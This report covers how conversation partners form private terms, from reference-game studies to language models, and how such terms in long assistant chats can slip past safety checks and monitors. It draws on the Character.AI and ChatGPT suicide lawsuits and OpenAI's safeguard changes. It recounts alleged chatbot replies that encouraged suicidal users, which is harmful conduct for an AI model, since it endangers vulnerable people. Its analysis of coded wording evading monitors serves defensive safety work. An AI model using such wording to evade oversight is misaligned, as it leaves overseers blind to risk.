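The whole gap between the columns comes from the difference in *b*. A monitor with the same common ground as the insiders would have the same curve and would understand the wording as well as they do. The recovery results are consistent with this. The models shared no history with the researcher who chose the code words, and one word was usually enough to make them fail. A code of this sort therefore works only between parties who share more with each other than with the monitor.

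Publicity reduces that advantage. People have explained "unalive" in dictionaries and news articles, and a model trained on those texts has much of a TikTok user's background knowledge. Without context, GPT-4 decoded five of the seven repurposed words that Fillies and Paschke tested, all of which were in use on TikTok by 2022. GPT-4o mini recovered the meaning only 40% of the time when the later study introduced one new code word. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and prompts differed, but the difference in results is in the direction the theory predicts.

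The study has important limitations, most of which Fillies and colleagues acknowledge. Models stood in for human readers, a researcher wrote all the altered text, and the test covered only one topic in English. It used only 20 sentences, so each one changes a detection score by five percentage points. Some reasonable synonyms may also have counted as failures because the similarity threshold was strict.

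The curve fitted the recovery results for code words well in most models, but for unknown spellings it fitted four of the seven models worse than a horizontal line would have.

The experiment also didn't compare how well a model recovered the same code word with and without earlier messages or a glossary, so it didn't measure the effect of common ground. The claim that *b* rises as people or models share more context is therefore an assumption of the theory.

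## How two partners build private terms, from the 1960s to AI assistants

Two people who keep talking about the same things soon need fewer words for them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with repeated reference games. One player describes a set of odd figures, a partner tries to pick them out, and they repeat this several times with the same figures. Long descriptions shrink to a word or two that would mean little to a stranger. The players end up with something like a code, although neither is trying to hide anything.

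Fillies and colleagues assumed that partners with more common ground can understand more heavily altered wording. Reference games come closer to testing this, because researchers can watch common ground build up from round to round. More recently, researchers have replaced one or both players with language models.

### From "an upside-down martini glass" to "the martini"

In 1964 Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to describe four abstract drawings so that a partner could put them in the right order. One participant called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". As the drawing came up again, this became "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass" and finally "the martini", according to *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004).

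The result fits poorly with a simple theory of naming that David Olson proposed in 1970. He held that speakers choose a description just detailed enough to pick out one thing from the alternatives. The alternatives here stayed the same, so by his theory the last description should have been as long as the first.

Krauss and Weinheimer found in 1966 that how much speakers shorten their descriptions depends on the listener. When a partner answered with remarks such as "uh-huh" and "which one?", descriptions fell from an average of ten words to two. Speakers who recorded their descriptions on tape for a future partner shortened them less, if at all. Speakers evidently need signs that somebody has understood them, as well as practice.

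### One figure through six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, let both players talk as much as they liked. Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black shape made from seven pieces, and many of the shapes vaguely resembled people. One student, the director, described the cards in order, and the other, the matcher, arranged the second set to match. They then repeated the task with the same figures in a new order. Eight pairs each played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and their error rate was only 2%.

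Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The table follows one director's name for one figure. Its last column gives the share of figures, across all eight pairs, that took only the simplest exchange, in which the director named the figure and the matcher replied with something like "okay".

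| Round | One director's words for one figure | Simplest exchanges, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | 18% |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" | 55% |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | 75% |
| 4 | "the ice skater" | 80% |
| 5 | "the ice skater" | 88% |
| 6 | "the ice skater" | 84% |

Olson's theory can explain the shortening within each round, where later figures are easier to describe because fewer cards remain. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each step towards the last card. In the sixth round, they used only 0.4 fewer, which suggests that they were relying on names they had already agreed on and paid little attention to which cards were left. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since an eight-word description can't lose 4.6 words at each of 11 steps.

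### How a description becomes a name

The director first proposes a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more detail, adds something or suggests an alternative. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked whether it was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director agreed. In the next round the director adopted the matcher's description and called the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

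A partner can accept a description by saying "okay" or just by letting the conversation move on. After that, either partner can reuse it without repeating all of it. Directors usually dropped details, so an angel flying away with two arms became "the angel". Sometimes they kept only one distinctive part, so "the guy in a sleeping bag" became "sleeping bag". An outsider who heard only "sleeping bag" might not realise that it referred to a person.

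*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term "grounding" for the process of making sure that both sides have understood. In one example, Alan says "my dogs" to Barbara, meaning his feet. The phrase works only if both of them come to believe that he means his feet.

In Clark's formal definition, a fact *p* is common ground for A and B when they have the information *i*:

*i*: A and B have information that *p* and that *i*.

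The definition refers to itself because each person's knowledge has to include the fact that they share it. Suppose a director and a matcher both privately think that a figure looks like an ice skater. In the first round, the director can't count on the matcher understanding "the ice skater", because neither knows how the other sees the figure. After one of them has used the phrase and the other has accepted it, both can rely on it.

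Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two employees of the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" at their first meeting. The rest is personal and comes from what two people have seen or discussed together. "Unalive" depends mostly on community common ground, because TikTok users who have never met can understand it. "The garden scene", the name for a poisoning in the novel-writing example at the start of this report, depends on personal common ground.

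Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined work, from the first proposal until both accept it. This differs from each speaker trying to say as little as possible.

In an invented example, a director can give a 30-word description that always works or a 10-word one that works 70% of the time. If the short one fails, the matcher asks a 5-word question and the director adds 20 words. Starting with the short description therefore takes the pair 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 17.5 words on average, which is less work than using the long one. In later rounds, "the ice skater" takes only three words and hardly ever needs a question.

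People also stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. A listener may let an unclear phrase pass to avoid an awkward interruption, hoping its meaning will become clear later. The two may then go on using the same words with different meanings. One pair in the tangram game never agreed on what a figure looked like, but they knew they disagreed, and the director ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun".

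### Different pairs, different names

Different pairs gave the same figure different names, such as "ice skater" and "ballerina". In a later experiment, people called a single tangram "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". Names learned from one pair therefore may not work with another.

Eight pairs is a small sample. Robert Hawkins, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman ran the game online for *Characterizing the dynamics of learning* (2019), with 83 pairs in their main confirmatory sample. They found that as the descriptions shrank, grammatical words dropped out and left short labels made of content words, according to a summary by Wang, Mishra and colleagues in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026).

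People also treat an agreed name as belonging to a particular pair. In a 1996 experiment by Susan Brennan and Clark, players who had to distinguish three shoes used names such as "the dress shoe". When that was later the only shoe in the set, most players kept saying "the dress shoe", although "the shoe" would have been enough. Pairs kept the name longer if they had established it more firmly. Players who got a new partner tended to drop it.

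Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact. Some researchers reserve "convention" for words that a whole community knows, while others also use it for pacts between two partners.

### What an overhearer misses

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark tested whether hearing a conversation is as good as taking part in it. Overhearers listened to pairs playing the matching game and tried to match the same cards, but couldn't speak to the players. The matchers in the pairs were nearly always right. The overhearers were right about 80% of the time in the first round and 90% by the fourth, according to *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

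Overhearers who started in the third round did worst, at 68 to 73%, even when they could stop and restart the recording. They had missed the long descriptions that the short names came from.

The first group had missed nothing, but they still made errors because they couldn't tell the director when a description didn't help them. A matcher who sees no ice skater can say so, and the director will try something else. The conversation moves on as soon as the matcher is satisfied, even if an overhearer is still confused. The players designed their explanations for each other, without trying to exclude anyone.

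Someone who reads a whole transcript is in much the same position as the overhearers who listened from the start, and someone who reads only the last few messages is like the latecomers. Some phrases, such as one director's "the one we got confused on last time", can't be understood without the history.

Each additional private name in a message can also make a latecomer less likely to understand all of it. If a latecomer has a 70% chance of understanding each of three names, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

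Someone reading a transcript may understand private terms better or worse than Schober and Clark's overhearers did. The overhearers chose from a small set of pictures, while a reader who comes across the phrase "the garden scene" has no list of possible meanings. But a reader with the complete transcript can search it for the first mention of a phrase, which is much easier than finding it in a recording.

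Wang, Li and colleagues gave seven vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, transcripts of conversations in which ten pairs of people matched photographs of dogs and baskets without error. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right between 46 and 77% of the time, depending on the model, the round and the pictures. Human overhearers usually improve as they hear more conversations by the same pair, but none of the seven models improved consistently.

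More context could make the task harder. GPT-4o's accuracy on the fourth conversation about the baskets was 25.8 percentage points lower when it received all four conversations at once than when it received them one after another. Giving it one description at a time raised its accuracy on the first conversation about dogs by 15.8 points, so part of its difficulty was keeping track of a long conversation. These models are old now, and some of their errors probably came from misjudging the pictures.

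### Training a model to shorten its wording

Researchers have built software that adapts to a partner in simpler versions of the game. In 2020 Hawkins and other colleagues built a model that had to identify one of four photographs from a person's typed description. After each choice, the person learned whether it was right. The model adapted as the same photographs came up again, according to *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). However, the model could not ask questions, and the photographs were much easier to tell apart than tangrams.

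*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) then tested general-purpose models on the same kind of task. The models could often understand a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they didn't shorten their own unprompted. Only some, such as GPT-4, could be made to do so, and they needed heavy-handed instructions.

One likely reason is that models aren't penalized for long messages, while people spend time and effort talking. In an invented example, a 56-word description works 99% of the time and a three-word name works 95% of the time. A model that earns one point for each success does better with the description, averaging 0.99 points instead of 0.95. If it also loses 0.002 points per word, the name does better, because the description earns 0.99 − 0.112 = 0.878 and the name earns 0.95 − 0.006 = 0.944. Training must still reward success, because a model trained only to be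 brief would do best by writing nothing.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru and colleagues trained models on both success and message length. They used simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model, both with a record of all earlier turns. The trained speaker then formed conventions with human listeners. The people never described anything to the model, so this test doesn't show whether it would have adopted their names for things.

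In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Artzi and Evan Wang gave versions of the open models Gemma and Llama extra training, first on example messages and then on preferences between messages. They report that the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% in a word-guessing game and did better than the ordinary versions at answering questions about documents over several turns. Language models can therefore learn to shorten their messages, but ordinary training hadn't taught them to.

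### GPT-5 in the same games

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs. Each pair described ten tangrams five times and took turns as director. After every turn, both players learned which figure was correct and which one the matcher had chosen.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per message at the start | Words per message at the end |
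|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 | 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 learned to understand each other almost perfectly but hardly shortened their messages. They mostly described shapes, while 68% of the descriptions in human pairs were comparisons such as "the ice skater". When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that it didn't adopt.

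Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to make comparisons, keep its messages short and shorten them as the game went on. A long description of a "leaping dancer" and its triangles could now shrink to "leaping dancer". In mixed pairs, the messages became about as short as those between people, but accuracy and the reuse of words remained lower. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions wrote short messages and still communicated very well.

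GPT-5 can therefore use short names, but it may need a partner that interprets the figures in a similar way. A person may not see the dancer GPT-5 describes. This is probably less of a problem when the partners are discussing a plot that one of them has already explained in words.

Zeng and colleagues were more pessimistic about GPT-5.2. They asked 89 pairs to match 12 unusual baskets over four rounds, with a person or the model in each role. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy, while pairs of models fell from 92% to 77%. In the first round, pairs of models also used about three times as many words as human pairs, despite instructions to be concise.

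Accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. It began at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions in the second round but kept introducing new words. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so some of the errors had nothing to do with naming. When people described the baskets to GPT-5.2, they shortened their descriptions over the rounds, but GPT-5.2 got no better at choosing the right basket.

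Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning, the text it can write to work through a problem before answering, to get quick replies. In a few extra games between two copies with reasoning turned on, last-round accuracy was between 92 and 100%. They ran each version only once or twice, and a single basket changes a game's score by more than eight points. Still, the decline without reasoning looks like poor evidence of what the model could do at its best. The messages stayed long in all versions.

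*TRACE* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhao and Conwell, who tested five earlier models. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game, but pairs of models developed no comparable conventions.

Two models may also use the same words without having agreed on anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues checked for this by comparing real partners with artificial pairs. They made each artificial pair by matching a round from one real pair with a round in which a different pair described the same figure at about the same stage. If shared wording comes from a shared history, real partners should share more wording than artificial pairs.

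Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. With GPT-5, the average share of turns with shared wording was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so any two copies of GPT-5 would apparently have described the figures in much the same way.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's. Nearly every long message will contain some expression that the partner also used, so real pairs could hardly score higher. The games with GPT-5 also ended as soon as a player revealed a figure's label, so each figure came up an average of 1.72 times, compared with 3.93 in the human games, and players had little chance to shorten anything.

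The evidence on shortening is stronger. Over a session, people cut the number of content words in their descriptions to about 30% of the starting number, while GPT-5 still used about 90%. People had begun to shorten their descriptions by the second mention of a figure.

### Who does the shortening in a chat

Models tested up to mid-2026 rarely shortened their own language much unless people instructed or trained them to. They could often follow a user's shortened names for distinctive photographs, but were unreliable with baskets and tangrams. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and may do better at both.

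With "the garden scene", the assistant mainly needs to understand the name. The user can coin it, and the assistant has the explanation in the same conversation. It doesn't have to recognise an ambiguous picture, so this should be easier than in most of these games. If the assistant replies with a full description of the scene, it may even restore the meaning that the short name left out.

However, assistants may accept a name too quickly. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models took steps to establish understanding far less often than people did. Early failures to do so predicted trouble later in the conversation. If a user mentions "the garden scene" and the assistant simply continues the story, the user will naturally assume it has understood, even if it has matched the name to the wrong scene.

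### How memory carries a term into the next conversation

An assistant can use a private term within a conversation because the software supplies the earlier messages along with each new one. A new conversation normally starts without those messages. In a very long conversation, the software may also drop or summarise the oldest messages, which often include the explanation of the term.

A memory feature gets around this by saving notes from one conversation and adding them to the model's input in another. Whether a private term survives depends on what the note contains. Suppose a user explains a poisoning in detail on Monday, calls it "the garden scene" for the rest of the evening, and returns on Thursday to revise it. The software might have saved any of these three notes.

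| Saved note | What the assistant can work out on Thursday |
|---|---|
| The user calls the poisoning chapter "the garden scene". | The name and its meaning |
| The user wants the garden scene to be slower. | The name, but not what happens in the scene |
| The user is writing a crime novel. | Neither, though the subject is a clue |

With the second note, the assistant is like an overhearer who arrived late. It can use the name fluently and still take it to mean a quiet conversation among the roses. The user remembers Monday's explanation and may not notice that the assistant no longer has it. Unlike Schober and Clark's overhearers, the assistant can ask what the name means, but it must first detect that it lacks the explanation.

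Switching to another company's assistant usually has the same effect as getting a new partner in a reference game. In these games, people tended to drop "the dress shoe" when they could see that they had a new partner. The change is harder to notice when the new assistant also replies in fluent prose and seems to know what the user is talking about.

The user explained the plot openly on Monday, so someone who reads only Thursday's conversation may find no mention of poison, even when the first note preserves the meaning.

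## Private terms and safety checks in long assistant conversations, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a man spends a long evening discussing his savings with an AI assistant. He wants to borrow against his house and put the money into shares in one small company. Early on, the assistant warns him that he could lose the house. He talks about watching the money grow, so the two start calling the plan "the garden" and investing money "planting". In message 200 he writes, "I'm planting the rest of the garden tomorrow. Can you write me a checklist?"

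A reviewer who sees only message 200 finds nothing to question. The man hasn't hidden anything, and the first few messages describe the plan in plain English. But the reviewer has arrived even later than the overhearers who joined a matching game in its third round. (This garden has no connection with the poisoning in the crime novel.)

A private term can get past both kinds of safeguard available to the company behind an assistant. The company can train the assistant to refuse some requests and to answer others with a warning or an offer of help. It can also run outside checks, in which another program or a person reads some of the messages and replies.

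### Three different failures

The assistant may miss the meaning of the term. For example, if the software has dropped the oldest messages, the assistant may answer message 200 with advice about seedlings.

Or the assistant may grasp the agreed meaning, in the sense that its replies depend on it, but fail to act on it. Its checklist then begins with a call to the bank and doesn't repeat the warning about the house.

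An outside safety check may also miss a meaning that the assistant has understood. A program that receives only message 200 will probably treat it as a message about gardening, even though the assistant is writing about a bank loan.

| What went wrong | Typical reply to message 200 | Evidence needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant missed the meaning | A list of seeds and tools | The reply and the earlier messages |
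| The assistant grasped the meaning but didn't act | A list of bank transfers with no warning | The reply and the earlier messages |
| An outside check missed what the assistant grasped | Any reply that depends on the real plan | A record of what the check received and decided |

Some replies are too vague to classify. "How exciting, go ahead!" could come from an assistant that has lost track of the loan or from one that is helping with it.

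Misunderstanding the term and failing to warn the user need different fixes. Suppose that in 100 such conversations the assistant interprets the term correctly in 90 and warns the user in 60 of those. Reminding it what "the garden" means might help in the 10 conversations where it missed the meaning, but not in the 30 where it understood the term and gave no warning. An outside check could catch some failures of both kinds, but hardly any if it reads only the latest message.

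### "Come home"

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He talked mainly to chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*, including Daenerys Targaryen. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) quotes from Garcia's complaint the last messages between Sewell and the Daenerys chatbot, sent shortly before he died. Sewell promised to come home, and the chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied, "please do my sweet king".

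Garcia alleges that the chatbot encouraged Sewell's suicide, which implies that "come home" had come to mean dying. In the quoted messages, the phrase could also have meant returning to the chat, or an event in the story that he and the chatbot were writing. Sewell had earlier told the character he would "keep living" and keep trying to get back to her, so at that point he connected returning to her with staying alive. He had also just found his phone, which his parents had taken away five days before he died.

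The exchanges quoted by the court don't show Sewell and the chatbot agreeing on a meaning for "come home". But Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents, says that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, a chatbot repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions. Someone who had read all this would have had good reason to worry about "come home", whatever the phrase had meant before.

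The reply "please do" could reflect either a missed meaning or a failure to act. Other conversations are better evidence of a failure to act, if Garcia's account is right. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges that Sewell had told the chatbot in plain words that he was suicidal. It also alleges that the chatbot kept bringing the subject up and told him that one of his doubts was no reason to hold back.

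The complaint also describes a test from June 2024, in which a user who claimed to be a child told a chatbot that they didn't want to be here anymore. The chatbot called the idea "too dangerous", then invited the user to "come to my reality". These replies mention the danger and still encourage the user, so a failure to recognize the user's meaning doesn't fully explain them. But they came from a test for the lawsuit, so they can't establish what happened in Sewell's last conversation.

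There is less evidence about outside checks. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the platform had no mechanism to protect Sewell or notify an adult. By August 2024 the platform did have a filter for replies that broke its guidelines, and in another test for the lawsuit that filter stopped sexual replies eight times. The public record doesn't establish which checks, if any, ran on Sewell's last messages. A list of words about suicide would not have matched "come home", and adding the phrase would have flagged ordinary messages about when someone will come home.

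In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers told the court that their most significant evidence so far was something Sewell had written to the chatbot minutes before he died. His words are redacted in the public copy of the filing, and Garcia said she hadn't been allowed to read them because the company claimed they were trade secrets. If he stated his intention openly, the private meaning of "come home" would matter much less, and the chatbot's failure to act would be much clearer.

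Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that Garcia's claims would make it liable for expressive content and violate its users' right to receive protected speech. Google said it had no role in the suicide, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character Technologies, expressed sympathy in a court filing but denied that he could be held liable.

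Judge Anne Conway let much of the case continue in May 2025. She had to assume Garcia's allegations were true at that stage, so her ruling didn't confirm them. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle without a trial. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The defendants also settled four other cases, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

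### "Goodnight Moon"

In the second case, Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI in 2026 over the death of her son, Austin Gordon. According to CBS News, she alleges that he had told ChatGPT he was sad and had discussed his mental health with it in detail. She says ChatGPT described the end of existence as peaceful and turned *Goodnight Moon*, his favourite picture book as a child, into what her complaint calls a "suicide lullaby". Courthouse News reports that he died by suicide and that a copy of the book lay beside him on 2 November 2025, three days after the conversation.

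Most messages that mention *Goodnight Moon* are presumably about bedtime. If Gray's account is right, the title gained a second meaning within one conversation, and a reviewer who saw the title out of context would have had no reason to worry.

But in the replies that Gray quotes, ChatGPT itself was writing about death, so a missed meaning can't explain them. On her account, it interpreted the meaning correctly but failed to act safely, and would have failed in the same way if the book had never come up. The news reports don't describe any separate checks that OpenAI ran on the conversation, so we can't tell whether one of those failed too.

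Gray's complaint concerns GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has acknowledged sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. According to Gray's dates, her son's conversation ended three days later. Either the software didn't move the conversation, moving it didn't help, or the harmful replies came before the move.

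OpenAI told CBS News that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments", working with mental health clinicians. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), it asked people to reserve judgment on such lawsuits, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. By then, a court had brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT together in one California proceeding but had not yet assigned a judge. OpenAI didn't name the cases.

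### What the companies changed

OpenAI had described a similar failure two months before Gordon's death. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), it acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

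The person in that example states the intention openly, without coded language. The example describes a failure to act, which could happen in a long conversation with no private terms. OpenAI also acknowledged that its outside classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

The following week, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. This helps only if the system first detects that a conversation is sensitive. If the text it checks contains only the term "the garden", it has no basis for switching models.

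By October 2025 OpenAI had revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to call for closer attention to indirect signals of possible self-harm or suicide. That month it published test results for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version.

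OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The accompanying chart covers conversations in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI had warned about this situation in August, so the result is encouraging. But a model could handle such requests well and still miss a term whose meaning depends on something said 150 messages earlier.

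The standard for a good response is uncertain, since clinicians who rated the models' responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. In February 2026 the company said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also planned to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support.

Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that it moderates its characters partly with "custom blocklists that we regularly expand", and that it was adding other moderation tools. A longer blocklist can keep out characters with openly harmful names or descriptions, but it can do very little about a meaning that a word takes on later in one user's conversation.

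### Tests of indirect language

Most research on indirect signs of distress concerns wording that a stranger could understand. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me". It measures the robustness gap, the difference in a detector's performance between the two groups. If a detector catches 95% of explicit statements and 70% of implicit ones, its gap is 25 percentage points.

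A careful reader can work out the implicit statement from ordinary English, but not the meaning of a private term like "the garden". A detector with no robustness gap could therefore still miss every private term.

The largest of these tests, *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), is also limited to single messages. Its 10,003 prompts contain indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm or distress, many of them from Singapore. They represent chats with counsellors, forum posts, searches and triage, where staff decide how urgently someone needs help. The researchers warn that AI systems may miss distress expressed in culturally specific ways, or may offer support that doesn't suit the setting. They label a message's intent separately from the kind of response it receives, which should make it easier to tell a missed meaning from a poor response.

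Models can also fail to respond to fairly direct statements. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) measured how often a model acknowledged the risk in a user's message. In the first turn of a conversation, the probability was 85% (95% confidence interval 68 to 94%) if the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% (16 to 43%) if the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The study's odds ratios imply a probability of about 48% for expressions of hopelessness.

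Indirect wording probably doesn't explain that pattern. Mentioning past suicidal thoughts is arguably more direct than saying one feels hopeless, yet the model acknowledged the risk less often when past suicidal thoughts were mentioned. It may have missed the risk or detected it without mentioning it, and the replies alone can't show which.

The model did better as people disclosed more, with the odds of an acknowledgment rising by 62% about every two turns. At that rate, a probability of 27% at the start of a conversation would rise to about 37% after two turns and 49% after four. This is consistent with OpenAI's warning about long conversations, because the test conversations were short and the users kept adding new information, while a user may have stopped explaining anything by message 200.

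None of these results isolates the effect of a term that a user and an assistant settled on together. An experiment could start with complete conversations in which a user makes a risky request using a private term. Researchers would then make a second version of each conversation, changing only the last message so that it states the request in plain words. If the assistant warned the user in 80% of the plain versions and 50% of the originals, the term would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. The 20% of plain versions without a warning would be failures to act on a plainly worded request.

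The researchers could then ask the assistant what the term meant, using a separate copy of each conversation. If the assistant answered correctly but gave no warning, that would suggest a failure to act. But the question might prompt the assistant to work out a meaning it had not been using, as with GPT-3 and dog whistles.

### Reading the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to give the safety check all the information the assistant has. The best evidence that using earlier messages helps comes from OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT to consider them when interpreting a later request. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

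OpenAI doesn't give the starting scores. If the 50% is a relative gain, the model had responded safely in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests before the change, since a 50% increase from there reaches 100%. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the scores would presumably be higher in ordinary use. The tests measured the assistant's own replies, so they are only indirect evidence that an outside check would improve in the same way.

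GPT-4o's results with the basket conversations suggest that a longer transcript can be harder for a model to use. Newer models may handle this better, but a safety check given the explanation of "the garden" can still fail to connect it with message 200.

Reading everything also takes far more computation. The next table counts the tokens an outside check has to read, assuming a conversation of 200 messages with 100 tokens each.

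| What the check reads | Total tokens |
|---|---|
| Each new message alone | 20,000 |
| Each new message plus 200 tokens of notes | 60,000 |
| The whole conversation after every 20 messages | 110,000 |
| The whole conversation after every message | 2,010,000 |

Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes about 100 times as much computation as reading each message once, although software can reduce this by reusing some earlier work. Checking after every 20 messages takes much less computation but may find a problem 19 messages late.

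False alarms can also build up. If a check wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless 200-message conversations. The operator therefore needs to judge the conversation as a whole rather than count suspicious sentences.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, includes instructions for judging whether a session shows suicidal thoughts. A reviewer should flag the session if several indirect statements together clearly suggest such thoughts, or if guarded language clearly refers to them in the full context. They should not flag an isolated ambiguous remark, obvious exaggeration or general distress without a wish to die. The examples of false triggers include "Byee" and discussions of end-of-life care.

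As with hateful code words, messages that suggest a risk of suicide are so rare that most of a check's flags can be wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. In a million messages, a check that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so about 4% of its flags would be right. An extra offer of support may do little harm in those 9,995 cases, but sending them all to human reviewers would be expensive and intrusive.

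A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may also learn about matters unrelated to the flag, such as a divorce, an illness or an employer's secrets. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users planned to harm others, and that it might report imminent threats to the police. It did not report self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

### Summaries and glossaries

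In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", brief notes that a specially trained model writes about warning signs in earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they don't serve as general memory.

In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company ran these tests itself and again gave no starting scores, but the results are still the most direct evidence that carrying context from one conversation to the next can help.

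Errors in a summary also carry over into later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. In the second case, many people would have a seriously inaccurate note attached to their later conversations.

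OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with the summaries and those written without them, which suggests that false alarms weren't a major problem. The summaries still raise a privacy concern, because a note that someone recently seemed suicidal is extremely sensitive and stays in use after the original conversation ends. At first OpenAI limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't cover the risky investment plan.

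They might also leave out what a private term means, as the saved notes did with "the garden scene". A glossary would record the meaning directly, with entries such as "the garden: the plan to borrow against the house and buy shares in one company". An outside check could read these entries along with each new message.

There is no direct evidence that glossaries work for this purpose. Kruk and colleagues offer some indirect support, since they found that models detected coded uses of dog whistles more easily when given the word and its hidden meaning. But the researchers already knew the meanings, whereas the assistant would have to write the glossary entries itself. If it misunderstood a term, the safety check would be given the wrong meaning.

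A person or a program would also have to keep the glossary up to date. "The garden" might mean the investment on Monday and the house by Thursday, and the man might also own a real garden. An old entry could then cause a false alarm when he asks about growing tomatoes. People also sometimes agree on words to get past safeguards, so an operator can't assume every important term has an honest explanation.

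A glossary of ten entries, at 20 tokens each, would add 200 tokens to every check, as in the second row of the table. That is little extra text to process, but the glossary gathers a person's most private references in one place. Deleting it at the end of the conversation would reduce the privacy risk, though the terms would be lost if the person came back to the subject.

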